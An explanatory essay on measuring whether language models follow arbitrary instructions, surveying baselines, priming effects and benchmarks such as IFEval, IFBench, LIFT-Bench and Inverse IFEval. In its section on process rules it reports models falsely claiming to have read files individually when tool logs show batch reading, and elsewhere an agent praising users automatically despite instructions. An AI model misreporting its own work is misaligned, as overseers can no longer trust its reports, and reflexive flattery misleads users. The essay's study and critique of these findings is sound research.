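# Invented arbitrary rules as tests of whether language models follow what an instruction says

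## Why an arbitrary rule is a useful test

People usually judge whether an instruction to a language model worked by looking at the output, but this can be misleading. A chat assistant told to be polite will reply politely, but it would almost certainly have done so anyway, so the reply is hardly evidence that the instruction had any effect.

Researchers therefore also test models with made-up, arbitrary rules, which have no practical purpose and which a model would rarely or never satisfy unless told to. One such rule is that every paragraph must end with a particular nonsense word. Ordinary documents do not have paragraphs like that, so if a model produces them, the prompt must have contributed. Determining which part of the prompt was responsible takes some care.

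### Where a model's habits come from

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. This gives it broad knowledge of language and facts, but *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) points out that it mainly trains the model to predict plausible continuations. Given a question, a model with only this training might answer it or might add more questions, because its training text contains both patterns. In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant by training it further on examples, preferences or rewards. However, *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that training on responses alone, with no instructions attached, is enough to produce a model that follows instructions, which suggests that the model had already learned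 some link between instructions and responses in pretraining.

Both stages of training give a model priors, which are the outputs it tends to produce when no rule requires anything else. Some priors come from how developers choose post-training examples. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) notes that developers curate these examples carefully and seldom include requests for deliberate typos or wrong answers, so models come to strongly favour clean spelling and correct answers without a stated rule.

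### Four explanations of compliance

When an output satisfies a rule, the simplest explanation is that the model would have satisfied it without being told. In *UNSPECIFIC*, Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had a model derive lists of 39 writing constraints from existing articles, then had GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, write an article on the same task without seeing the constraints. When the constraints described what two similar articles had in common, GPT-4.1 Mini's articles met 53% of them for news, 54% for blogs and 61% for stories. One of these general constraints was "Include detailed accounts of the middle portion of events", which is hard to violate. Constraints drawn from a single article were more specific, and the model's articles met only 19 to 30% of them. Sharma and colleagues conclude that an informative constraint is one that a model should rarely satisfy unless told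 to.

Another possibility is that the rule's words primed the output. A word that appears in a prompt becomes more likely to appear in the response, whatever the prompt says about it. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) names this contextual entrainment and reports it in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, even when the words in the prompt were a random sample. Meaning still affected the size of the effect, which was larger when the prompt contained a false statement. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the effect as a difference:

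Δ log π(w | c, q) = log π(w | c, q) − log π(w | q)

Here π is the probability that the model assigns, w is a word that occurs in the context c, and q is the query that follows. A positive value means that adding the context made the word more likely. This complicates a test of instructions because a rule that requires a nonsense word has to contain that word, which can make the word more likely whether or not the model follows the rule. When a rule bans a word, the same effect makes compliance harder.

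Post-training may also have taught the model the specific rule being tested. A model rewarded thousands of times for answering in lower case may follow a familiar request for lower case and still fail on an equally simple rule it has never seen. Developers can train on the rule types of any public test, including IFEval, a 2023 benchmark of rules that a program can check. Inventing a new rule reduces this risk, though it is hard to prove that a rule is new. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of fictional languages. They searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found one of them, in unrelated contexts. They acknowledge that such a search makes prior exposure much less likely but does not rule it out.

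The remaining explanation is content-driven following, in which the model complies because of what the rule says, rather than because of its prior or the mere presence of the rule's words. It is recognisable because changing the rule should change the output to match. If "end each paragraph" becomes "begin each paragraph", the nonsense word should move to the start of each paragraph.

These explanations can all be partly true of the same output. An arbitrary rule makes it unlikely that the prior explains the output, and a newly invented one makes drilling unlikely as well. Priming could still explain the output in either case, so it needs a separate control.

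### Adherence and incremental effect

Arbitrary rules lend themselves to measurement because researchers can often write them as verifiable constraints, that is, rules about the output that a short program can check. Adherence, written A, is the chance that an output passes the check when the rule is in the prompt. Incremental effect, written B, subtracts what would have happened anyway:

A = Pr(pass | rule present)

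B = A − Pr(pass | neutral text of equal length in the rule's place)

Replacing the rule with neutral text of equal length changes only the prompt's content, whereas deleting it would also shorten the prompt and move everything after it. *Dead Text or Binding Clause?* (Zhu, 2026) uses such replacements to measure the effect of rules for writing code.

The following example is hypothetical, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic.

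| Rule | Pass rate with the rule (A) | Pass rate when the prompt only mentions the word | Pass rate with neutral text | Incremental effect (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use no commas" | 90% | not measured | 60% | 30 points |
| "End each paragraph with the word brimble" | 70% | 10% | 0% | 70 points |

The comma ban has the higher adherence rate, but 60% of the outputs had no commas even without the ban (the replies would have to be short). The ban raised this to 90%, an effect of 30 points, and even perfect adherence could not have raised the effect above 40. The brimble rule fails more often but changes the output far more, since no output satisfied it unprompted. Its effect is also easier to detect. With 30 independent outputs in each condition, the comma ban's effect would be about three standard errors (the usual measure of sampling noise) from zero, and the brimble rule's would be more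 than eight.

The column for mere mention deals with priming. Suppose the prompt remarks that "brimble" is an entry in an old word list and asks for nothing to be done with it. If 10% of outputs then pass, those 10 points are an exposure effect: a change in output caused by words appearing in the prompt, whether or not the prompt asks for their use. The 70 points divide as follows:

B = (mention − neutral) + (A − mention) = (10 − 0) + (70 − 10) = 10 + 60

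So 10 points come from exposure and 60 from content, provided the two prompts are otherwise closely matched. If the instruction is also longer than the remark, or closer to the end of the prompt, those differences may account for some of the 60 points.

In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, obeyed a comma ban in 99.2% and 97.5% of 120 responses, respectively. Measuring the ban's effect also requires knowing how often the same models would have avoided commas without it. Long explanatory answers almost always contain commas, so the effect there would be close to the full figure. One-line answers often contain none, so the effect there would be smaller.

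Zimmerman and colleagues ran a real version of the brimble comparison. They requested an ordinary English story of about 20 sentences, then an ordinary story with a list of rare letter pairs in the prompt, and then a story in a new language built from those same pairs. They collected 50 outputs per condition from each model and measured what share of all letter pairs in the text came from the list. For GPT-4o, the median shares were 0, 0.002 and 0.566. Seeing the pairs in the prompt had a detectable effect, but it was tiny compared with the effect of the instruction. For Llama, included as a base model (one without post-training), they could not reliably distinguish the stories written under the instruction from those written after exposure alone. The prompts were similar but not identical, so the gap for GPT-4o is strong evidence that the model followed the content of the instruction, but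 not an exact measure of how much it did so.

### Neutral rules, against-prior rules and redefinitions

A failure to follow an arbitrary rule means different things depending on whether the rule goes against the model's habits. A rule to write "brimble" is neutral, because models have no settled habit of avoiding the word, only no reason to write it. If a model leaves the word out, it probably lost track of the rule, gave it too little weight against the rest of the prompt, or could not carry it out at the right place. Whether a rule is neutral also depends on the model. A ban on colons, which looks as innocuous as a ban on commas, went against the same Llama model's habit of writing headings such as "Step 1:". In *One Token Away from Collapse*, that model obeyed the ban only 65.8% of the time, against 96.7% for Qwen.

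Against-prior rules deliberately require the opposite of what the model does by default. Farajidizaji and Raina gave the Qwen3.5 family of models multiple-choice questions with two instructions, one to answer correctly and one to select an incorrect option. For the questions a model answered correctly under the first instruction, they measured how often it still gave the correct answer under the second. On RACE-Middle, a set of school reading-comprehension questions, the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) did so 95.7% of the time and the largest (27 billion) 4.2%.

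Restricting the count in this way is important, because a model that guesses among four options will "obey" an instruction to be wrong three times in four. The overall accuracies also allow a rough estimate of incremental effect. The smallest model chose a wrong option 29.9% of the time when told to be right and 31.0% when told to be wrong, a difference of about one point. For the largest model the rates were 5.0% and 95.8%, a difference of about 91 points. (The comparison prompt asked for the right answer and was not neutral text, so these are approximations.)

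Failure on an against-prior rule therefore points to a habit that the instruction did not override, provided that the model can do the underlying task. Farajidizaji and Raina's measure shows when this happens but not why. Wording may be part of the reason, since results for the middle-sized models varied widely across three phrasings of the same instruction. Larger models did not always do better. On one set of arithmetic problems, where the instruction was to return twice the answer, the 27-billion-parameter model reverted to the ordinary answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter model (17.7% against 5.2%). Task difficulty is another possible confound, and *Absurd World* (2026) tries to limit it by using small, fully specified tasks whose rules contradict learned expectations.

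A redefinition keeps a familiar symbol and changes what it stands for. In a task from *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the prompt redefines π as 462 and then asks for the first digit of π. The model has to choose between 4, which follows from the rule, and 3, which follows from what it has learned about π. In every model series tested, the smallest model beat chance on this task, but in more than half of the series the largest model scored at or below chance. Those models are now several generations old, but *Code over Words* (2026) found a related pattern in somewhat newer ones. Llama-3-70B was more resistant to changed game rules than its 8-billion sibling when the rules were in plain language, but its resistance disappeared when the researchers wrote the rules as variable assignments in code. They attribute the failures to interference from the words' usual associations rather than to weak reasoning,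 and the recovery in code supports this explanation. A model that fails a redefinition may therefore still be able to apply the same rule to a symbol that has no prior associations.

Interpreting a partial score requires a suitable baseline. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) includes older results for ChatGPT under counterintuitive instructions, including a rule that flipped truth values. The model got 70 to 80% of the resulting states right. Guessing would give 50%, and ignoring the rule would give 0%, because every answer would be reversed. The model therefore did not follow the rule reliably, but it could not have reached that score by ignoring it. The same model did much worse on a stricter step-by-step score, mostly 10 to 20%, and the researchers advise caution about the higher figure.

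Success on a redefinition can be fragile as well. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one common word as another, across 870 ordered word pairs. In one example, the model was told to read "letter" as "mouse" and then completed a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. On average, the instruction raised the probability of the word it called for ("letter" in this example) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%. But adding one ordinary sentence about a mouse after the instruction made "mouse" the preferred completion again. A redefinition may therefore fail because of later text in the prompt that counts against the rule, as well as because of the old meaning.

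Goworek and Dubossarsky also caution against reading too much into the successes. Their instruction was about how to interpret a word, but their test measured which word the model produced. A model could pass by treating "mouse" as having a new name, or by simply preferring to write one word where it would have written the other. Both methods use the content of the instruction, but only the first looks much like a change in what a word means to the model.

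The same gap exists for every kind of arbitrary rule. If a model ends each paragraph with "brimble" when the rule requires it, and almost never does so when the prompt merely mentions the word, then it must in some form have used the information that the word goes at the end. Zimmerman and colleagues similarly argue that their models represent some of a rule's content, but they expressly do not claim human-equivalent understanding. A person given the brimble rule could probably also explain it, wonder what it was for and notice if it made a letter of condolence absurd, but checking for "brimble" tests none of these abilities. A missing "brimble" also doesn't prove that the model failed to represent the rule. Zimmerman and colleagues note that, in their own output-based tests, a model may have represented a rule but been unable to produce the form it required.

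## Benchmarks of checkable output rules

Researchers tested language models on invented material before chat assistants became common. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-3 definitions of made-up words and asked it to use each one in a sentence. Most of the sentences were sensible, though this was an informal demonstration with only a few words. In *The Turking Test* (2020), Efrat and Levy gave a large pretrained model instructions that ranged from finding the nth word of a sentence to writing test questions from crowdworker guidelines. The model did badly on all of these tasks and often ignored the instructions. *LMentry* (2022), by Efrat, Honovich and Levy, automatically scored models on tasks that are trivial for people, such as writing a sentence that contains a given word or picking the longer of two words. The largest models of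 the time still made mistakes.

### How IFEval works

IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), made automatic scoring the usual way to test instruction following. It uses only verifiable constraints, so that scoring needs neither human graders, who are slow and expensive, nor model graders, which may be biased or wrong. It excludes instructions such as "write with a funny tone" because people can reasonably disagree about whether a response obeys them.

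The benchmark has 25 types of rule. Each type is a template with blanks, such as a word and the number of times it should appear, and a short program checks whether a response complies. Zhou and colleagues chose rules that were easy to verify or common in real applications. Some are often useful, such as replying in JSON (a standard data format) or staying under a word limit. Others are close to arbitrary, such as wrapping the whole response in double quotation marks or separating two answers with six asterisks.

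To build the prompts, Zhou and colleagues took simple requests and added one to three randomly selected rules to each. They used a language model to find illogical combinations, which they removed, and to rephrase the remaining prompts so that a good score would not depend on one phrasing. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand, which left 541.

The strict score simply applies the program to the response. This sometimes fails a response that a person would accept. If the rule is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, the formatting marks break the match. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose score, based on three edits to the response: removing asterisks, deleting the first line (often "Sure, here it is:") and deleting the last line. Applying these edits in every combination, including none of them, gives eight versions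 of the response:

strict(response, rule) = 1 if the program accepts the response, otherwise 0

loose(response, rule) = 1 if the program accepts at least one of the eight versions, otherwise 0

Loose scoring, by contrast, can pass responses that break a rule. For example, a response of two 60-word lines breaks a 100-word limit but passes once the first line is removed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge such errors and treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one.

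They also report two scores. The instruction-level score is the share of all rules that the model followed, and the prompt-level score is the share of prompts in which it followed every rule. If a model follows each rule 84% of the time and its failures are independent, it would follow all three rules in a three-rule prompt about 59% of the time (0.84³). The original results were as follows.

| Model | Prompt level, strict | Instruction level, strict | Prompt level, loose | Instruction level, loose |
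|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9% | 83.6% | 79.3% | 85.4% |
| PaLM 2 Small (Google) | 43.1% | 55.8% | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Suppose a user asks for an essay about AI in hospitals that uses the word "AI" at least three times. IFEval's program counts the matches for "AI" in the response and returns true if there are three or more. A good essay passes, but so does the response "AI AI AI", because the program checks nothing else. The IFEval score does not depend on whether the model wrote an essay, so a high score is evidence only that the model follows the added rules.

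### IFBench and the problem of familiar rules

IFEval soon became too easy. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) report in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that many leading models scored above 80%, including some with only about 2 billion parameters. They also found that many developers' technical reports described work on instruction following, usually by generating training data for it. Nvidia's report on Nemotron-4 340B described combining synthetic requests with rules from IFEval's own list. A high score could therefore simply reflect practice on those 25 types of rule.

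In July 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues released IFBench, which has 58 new rule types in seven categories: counting, ratios, words, sentences, format, copying from the prompt, and "custom". They collected some of the rules from people who use language models and wrote the rest to cover basic skills, keeping only rules that a Python function could check. One rule requires two declarative sentences for every question in the response. They took the requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, using only prompts left out of its public release. Human annotators then checked that each rule made sense with its request, since a rule about code does not suit a request for a summary. The finished benchmark has 300 prompts, each with one or two rules.

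Leading models did much worse on these rules. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50%. Tülu 3 8B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 82.4% on IFEval but only 28.9% on IFBench. The two benchmarks share a basic task and scoring method, so Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval, meaning they had learned its particular rules without learning to follow new ones equally well.

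That explanation is plausible, but the gap alone does not establish it. Pyatkin and colleagues also aimed to include challenging rules, and keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions throughout an answer is harder than leaving out commas, so a model that had never seen either benchmark would probably still do worse on IFBench. To separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, researchers would need new rules that are no harder than the old ones, or a model whose developers could show they had kept IFEval's rules out of its training.

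The July 2025 scores also do not show how large the gap was in late 2026, because every model in that comparison has had successors. Researchers still use both benchmarks. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) evaluates its training method on IFEval and IFBench. It also uses an older benchmark, FollowBench, in which GPT-4o-mini judges whether the model followed instructions that code cannot verify.

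### Longer lists and local rules

Purpura, Wang and colleagues at the bank Capital One introduced MOSAIC in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026). They designed it because, they argue, many of IFEval's rules have little to do with real work and existing benchmarks use too few rules at once. Each MOSAIC prompt combines a writing task, such as a marketing email or an internal memo, with a product and between one and 20 rules from a pool of 21. The rules include keeping sentences to 25 words, avoiding certain keywords and supporting every significant claim with a reason.

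The rules are listed separately from the task, so Purpura and colleagues could change their number and order without changing the task. They generated 765,472 prompts and sampled 4,000 so that each rule appeared about equally often in lists of every length and at every position. They could then calculate how often models followed each rule and each pair of rules together, and how compliance changed with a rule's position in the list.

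The pairwise score can reveal conflicts between rules. If a model follows one rule 90% of the time and another 80% of the time, independently, it should follow both about 72% of the time. A much lower figure would suggest that the rules conflict, as a rule for JSON output and a rule for dashed lists might. Across five models, Purpura and colleagues found that compliance varied with the type, number and position of the rules, and that some pairs of rules made each other easier to follow while others conflicted. Some models followed rules near the start of the list more often, and others followed those near the end more often.

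LIFT-Bench, from *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), gives a model a topic and an outline and attaches each rule to a single section of the document. In one example, the model has to write about the Ice Hockey World Championships, and the history section has to be in German and contain the word "tournament" at least three times. The checker examines only that section, so German elsewhere in the document does not count.

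Goldstein and colleagues also tried to fix the "AI AI AI" problem. Besides rules that a program checks, LIFT-Bench has rules about what each section must discuss, and these count for much of the score. A response that obeys every formatting rule but contains no meaningful document scores close to zero. However, a language model has to judge the content rules, and it makes mistakes. Its F1 score against human annotations was 0.73. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

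The evaluation covered 17 models, including several released in 2026. When each rule applied to one section, the strongest models scored close to the maximum, with GPT-5.5 averaging 0.96, Kimi K3 0.95 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.94. Adding rules to other sections barely affected these models but steadily lowered the scores of the much smaller GPT-5 nano. Scores were lower on the benchmark's "flat" tasks, which have no outline and apply every rule to the whole response, as in IFEval and IFBench. Kimi K3 led with an average of 0.84, while GPT-5.5 fell to 0.71 and GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.66. No model exceeded 0.85 on either set of flat tasks.

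These results suggest that recent models still break rules that cover a whole response, even when the prompt contains far fewer of them. They do not show how the same models would do on IFBench, because LIFT-Bench uses different rules, gives partial credit and depends partly on a judge. It is also hard to explain why GPT-5 nano matched GPT-5.5 on the flat tasks, at 0.71, but fell far behind it on the structured ones, averaging 0.59. If flat scores mainly reflected a general ability to follow instructions, the smaller model should have trailed on the flat tasks too.

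| Benchmark | Prompts | Most rules in one prompt | Where a rule applies | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541 | 3 | whole response | use no commas |
| IFBench | 300 | 2 | whole response | two statements for every question |
| MOSAIC | 4,000 | 20 | whole response | no sentence over 25 words |
| LIFT-Bench | 784 | 80 | one section or whole response | write this section in German |

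### The missing baseline

The headline scores of all these benchmarks measure how often responses comply with a rule, not how much the rule increases compliance. For example, Zhou and colleagues illustrate IFEval with a question about who built the first artificial ice rink and the rule "Use less than 487 words". The response in their example passes with about a dozen words, but almost any response to that question would be short enough even without the rule.

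Without being told to, almost all models would meet a generous word limit, but few would add a postscript or separate two answers with six asterisks. The average over all 25 types combines both kinds of rule, so we cannot tell from it how much of the score a model would have achieved without the instructions.

Leaving out the baseline could change which model looks better. Suppose model X satisfies a set of rules 70% of the time without being told and 85% when told, while model Y goes from 40% to 80%. X has the higher benchmark score, but the instructions raised Y's rate by 40 points and X's by 15. X may still be the better choice for someone who wants a product that gives the right output, but Y provides stronger evidence that models act on what a rule says.

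MOSAIC's practical rules make the problem worse because they include some that a competent model would probably follow in a marketing email anyway, such as avoiding internal contradictions, using positive language and making the purpose of the text clear. These rules resemble the general writing constraints that GPT-4.1 Mini often met without seeing them, so their baseline compliance rates are probably high too. A benchmark of realistic rules may therefore predict well how useful a model will be at work but provide little evidence of why it complied.

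It would not be difficult to measure the baseline, meaning how often answers obey a rule the model hasn't been given. IFBench comes close in its multi-turn setting, where the conversation contains an ordinary answer to a request and the user then asks for a rewrite that obeys a rule. Running the checker on the first answers too would show how often they already complied, but this would be a proper baseline only if the model under test had written them.

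### Rules about manner

IFEval and IFBench are also limited to rules that a program can check, whereas companies often give their chatbots instructions about manner, such as being warm without flattering the user. Good results on checkable rules would be more informative if they predicted compliance with instructions about manner.

In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, a paper for a human-computer interaction conference, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) examined this in a deployed system. They audited an agent built on GPT-4o that had guided people through four days of reflection about their careers in a 2025 randomised trial. Between the trial's two studies, its designers rewrote the agent's system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation), so the same model worked under two sets of rules.

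The transcripts contained 17,930 turns from 185 participants. Nepal and colleagues defined nine things the agent might do in a turn, such as praising, advising or challenging the participant. Two people independently coded a sample of turns, and the researchers then labeled the rest using language models selected because they agreed well with the human coders.

| Behaviour | First prompt | Rate | Second prompt | Rate |
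|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most two sentences in a turn | be concise | 24% | keep replies to 1–2 sentences | 72% |
| Several questions in one turn | ask one question at a time | 39% | no such limit | 42% |
| Praise or reassurance | do not overdo it | 84% | do not automatically validate everything | 52% |
| Challenge | no instruction | 1.1% | ask gently challenging questions | 1.2% |

The second prompt's length limit appeared to have a large effect (48 points), but the instruction to challenge people had almost none. More than half of the participants in the second study completed the programme without being challenged. A test of the length rule alone would have made the agent seem to follow instructions fairly well and would not have detected this failure.

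Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only checkable rules and none about manner. Their figures support a weaker claim. The agent also broke some checkable rules. It asked several questions at once about as often when the prompt forbade it as when it did not, and only 7% of sessions in the first study reached the required minimum of 15 participant responses. It kept to the length limit in 82% of turns early in a session but in only 62% after the fifteenth turn. Praise fell by 32 points under the firmer wording, so an instruction about manner may have had a substantial effect, even though the agent still praised people in half its turns.

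It is also unclear what rate of praise would count as compliance. The agent praised people in 52% of turns, which is not strictly validating everything, but its praise looks automatic because it depended little on what people had said. The rate was between 48% and 57% whether they were exploring options, describing a bad day, revising a plan or giving a minimal answer, and rose to 67% only when they committed to something. The coding category was broad, and brief remarks such as "Great" made up about 40% of the cases in the hand-coded sample. Without them, praise would still appear in roughly a third of turns.

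The comparison between the two prompts is not controlled. The first study recruited students and the second a national sample of young adults, so differences between the participants may account for some of the changes. Human coders also agreed least beyond chance on the challenge category, although this statistic tends to be low for rare behaviours. The audit covers one model from 2025 under two prompts. It is good evidence that a model that follows a length limit may not follow an instruction about manner, but it cannot show how common such differences are in newer models.

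### Rules about process

Some instructions concern how a model should do a task, and the final text may contain no sign of whether it complied. An auditor might tell an assistant to open 50 files one at a time, only for it to summarise them all with a single batch command and report that it had read each one. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested such instructions by examining the log of tools that the model used. The measure that gives the paper its title is a difference between two rates:

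compliance gap = share of sessions in which the model claims to follow the procedure − share in which the log shows that it did

In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files, and each model ran ten sessions under each of four versions of the prompt. In the default version, no model read the files individually in any of the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 claimed compliance in all ten of its sessions, a gap of 100 percentage points between claimed and actual compliance. Shin presents this as evidence that models promise to follow a procedure and then do something else.

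The result is hard to interpret because Shin describes the default prompt only as "check these files". If that was the whole instruction, the models broke no rule and the 0% is a baseline. In that case, explicitly banning batch reading had a large effect relative to the baseline in most of the models.

| Model | Files read individually, default version | Files read individually, told not to batch read |
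|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 93% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |

Other details suggest that the default prompt did include the procedure. It is unclear how a model could otherwise claim to follow it. Also, a version that Shin describes only as mentioning a deadline raised individual reading to 100% in three of the models, which would be strange if the prompt contained no instruction to read files individually. If the prompt did include the procedure, the 0% is a real failure, which the explicit ban fixed in four of the six models. Whether or not it did, the table shows that wording mattered a great deal and that two of the six models mostly or entirely ignored even a direct prohibition. It does not support a general claim that models ignore instructions about process.

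Shin also compared different kinds of procedure. Models recorded a reason for each decision in 97% of cases but masked personal information before analysing a document in only 4%. Shin thinks training rewards detailed explanations but not procedural steps that don't improve the text. This may be correct, but models often give reasons without being told to, so the 97% could largely reflect what they would do anyway. Removing the batch tool raised individual reading from 0% to about 75%, but this is weak evidence of obedience because the models then had few other ways to do the task.

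Whether a reader could detect the failures from text alone is a separate matter. Nine non-expert raters looked at the written output of 29 sessions, and their majority verdict did not correctly identify any of the 15 compliant ones. Shin supports this finding with a theorem about the part of a model's behaviour that its text does not predict:

D = B − E[B | Y]

B is what the model did, Y is what it wrote, E[B | Y] is the average behaviour to expect given the text, and D is the difference between B and E[B | Y]. Shin assumes that D is statistically independent of Y, so no analysis of the text can recover D. This is close to true by definition, since D excludes everything the text predicts about average behaviour. The theorem does not show that D is large. Language models that judged the same sessions from the text were right 40 to 53% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for random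 guessing among the three possible answers, so the text probably did contain some information about what had happened.

Tool logs avoid this difficulty, because a program can check a log as easily as it can count commas. Researchers could also use them to test arbitrary rules about process, such as reading the files in reverse alphabetical order and opening the third one twice, which a model would hardly ever do by default.

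## Which rules fail and what the failures show

A checker or a tool log can show that a model broke a rule, but not why. The model may have been unable to do what the rule required, fallen back on a habit the rule was supposed to override, or given priority to other rules in the prompt or to the task itself. A benchmark scores all of these failures as zero, but they imply different things about whether the model follows the content of its instructions. For example, someone who writes 104 words under a 100-word limit has probably read the limit, while someone who writes 600 may not have.

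### Operations that are hard to carry out

Pyatkin and colleagues broke down scores on IFEval and IFBench by type of rule. They tested a version of Tülu 3 8B before and after constraint training, which rewards a model whenever a program confirms that its response obeys a rule. The training used IFEval's rule types and 29 new ones, but none of IFBench's. They also trained the Qwen2.5 7B base model this way.

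| Rule category | Tülu 3 8B before | Tülu 3 8B after | Qwen2.5 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval: format | 94.2% | 99.2% | 94.4% |
| IFEval: upper and lower case | 82.9% | 92.0% | 93.3% |
| IFEval: keywords | 79.3% | 95.4% | 93.2% |
| IFEval: length | 68.6% | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| IFBench: count | 45.3% | 53.1% | 67.7% |
| IFBench: format | 35.2% | 64.3% | 68.1% |
| IFBench: sentences | 13.3% | 36.7% | 71.1% |
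| IFBench: words | 7.0% | 48.1% | 67.0% |

Before the training, the Tülu model scored 94.2% on IFEval's format rules but only 7.0% on IFBench's word rules and 13.3% on its sentence rules. The sentence-rule score is imprecise because IFBench has only three such rules and 300 prompts. If all rule types appear about equally often, that score is based on perhaps 15 to 30 responses.

Seven of the 13 word rules depend on the letters or sounds inside words, which a language model does not receive directly. One of these rules requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, another allows only words with a prime number of letters, and a third requires words with odd and even numbers of syllables to alternate. Before text reaches the model, software splits it into tokens (usually common words or fragments of words) and replaces each token with a number, so the model receives a number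 for "mouse" rather than its five letters. It can still learn the spelling, because its training text includes dictionaries, alphabetical lists and people spelling words out. But it has to learn the spelling of each token separately and then recall it at the right moment.

Counting is hard for a related reason. The words written so far aren't numbered in the input, so the model has to work out its position from the text each time it chooses a token. An exact target also requires planning, because the model cannot delete words if it overshoots. If a sentence has to be three words longer than the previous one, the model must choose a structure that can end at the right word.

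The same pattern appears with more ordinary rules. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested GPT-4o on one rule at a time, mostly of the kinds found in IFEval. The model always followed a ban on commas and a request for a title, but it met a sentence count only 73% of the time and what the benchmark calls a "specific character count" only 62% of the time. In programming tasks, it always included a licence notice but followed a rule about the length of variable names only 79% of the time.

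The Tülu model's score of 45.3% on IFBench's "count" category before training seems to be an exception, but it is weak evidence that the model could count. Many of the rules in this category only set a minimum, such as a certain number of pronouns or different words, so a long answer could meet some of them by accident.

*Inverse IFEval* gives an example of a letter-level failure. Claude 4 Opus had to add the letter b to the end of every word in an answer about China's Grand Canal. The model wrote "Theb Grandb Canalb isb" and continued this way for several paragraphs, but at one point it turned "unify" into "unifytb". A strict check would fail the response, but the model could hardly have produced it without using the content of the rule, because no ordinary text looks like this.

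Constraint training raised the Tülu model's score on word rules from 7.0% to 48.1% without changing how it split text into tokens, so many of its earlier failures must have had a cause other than tokenization or been correctable with training. The Qwen model did better still, especially on sentence rules. Unlike the Tülu model, it learned to write out its reasoning before answering, which gave it space to draft and count. Pyatkin and colleagues also trained the same Qwen model without this reasoning format, starting from its post-trained version. That model scored 45.9% on IFBench overall, compared with 53.7% for the one that reasoned first. Because the two had different starting points, reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

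### Habits that override the rule

*Inverse IFEval* tests for failures in which a model can do what the prompt requires but falls back on a habit from post-training. The researchers listed conventions that post-training examples usually follow, such as commenting code and answering correctly, and wrote questions that ask for the opposite. The benchmark has 1,012 questions in eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. Five language models judge the answers, each handling the question types it scored most accurately, and their verdicts matched human-verified scores about 98% of the time.

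The following English scores are for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The "Thinking" version reasons before it answers, and the "Instruct" version answers directly.

| Question type | What the prompt involves | o3 | Qwen3 Thinking | Qwen3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | a multiple-choice question with no correct option | 56.7 | 5.9 | 34.8 |
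| Intentional textual flaws | a set number of typos | 88.4 | 56.6 | 35.7 |
| Code without comments | working code with no comments | 82.9 | 79.7 | 85.4 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | ten pieces of advice without a list or paragraphs | 68.4 | 57.9 | 21.7 |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | exactly five correct answers to ten easy questions | 78.9 | 58.4 | 21.9 |
| Instructional induction | a trick version of a familiar puzzle | 70.6 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
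| Mid-turn modification | several requests, with later ones cancelling earlier ones | 84.6 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| Counterfactual answering | an answer based only on a false passage | 82.1 | 68.5 | 51.9 |

o3 had the highest overall score in both languages (75.7 in English and 76.5 in Chinese), and Qwen3-30B Instruct had the lowest (30.4 and 31.4). These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

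The overall score partly measures things other than whether a model follows a rule that conflicts with its habits. Question correction was the hardest type for many models, but its prompts contain no such rule. In one example, two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model has to choose their 20-day total from four options between 1,516 and 1,519. The correct total, 1,520, is not among them. To pass, the model has to point out the error, but a model that picks the nearest option is arguably following the instruction. Instructional induction similarly tests whether a model reads a puzzle carefully.

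The types with explicit rules are better evidence, and they show that a model's habits can vary greatly in strength. In English, GPT-4.1 scored 82.9 on writing code without comments but only 30.8 on giving deliberately incorrect answers. This may be because commenting code is a weak habit, or because many programmers ask for code without comments while few people ask an assistant to get exactly half of a quiz wrong.

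Some models also ranked much lower on *Inverse IFEval* than on IFEval. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, fell from fourth to ninth of 15, Kimi K2 from eighth to 12th, and Claude 4 Opus without thinking from seventh to tenth. Qwen3-235B Instruct fell furthest, from fifth to 13th in the paper's chart or 15th in its text. These models may have practised familiar rules without learning to override their habits. But the drops could also reflect other differences between the benchmarks, since *Inverse IFEval* includes trick questions, long passages and tasks that require exact counting.

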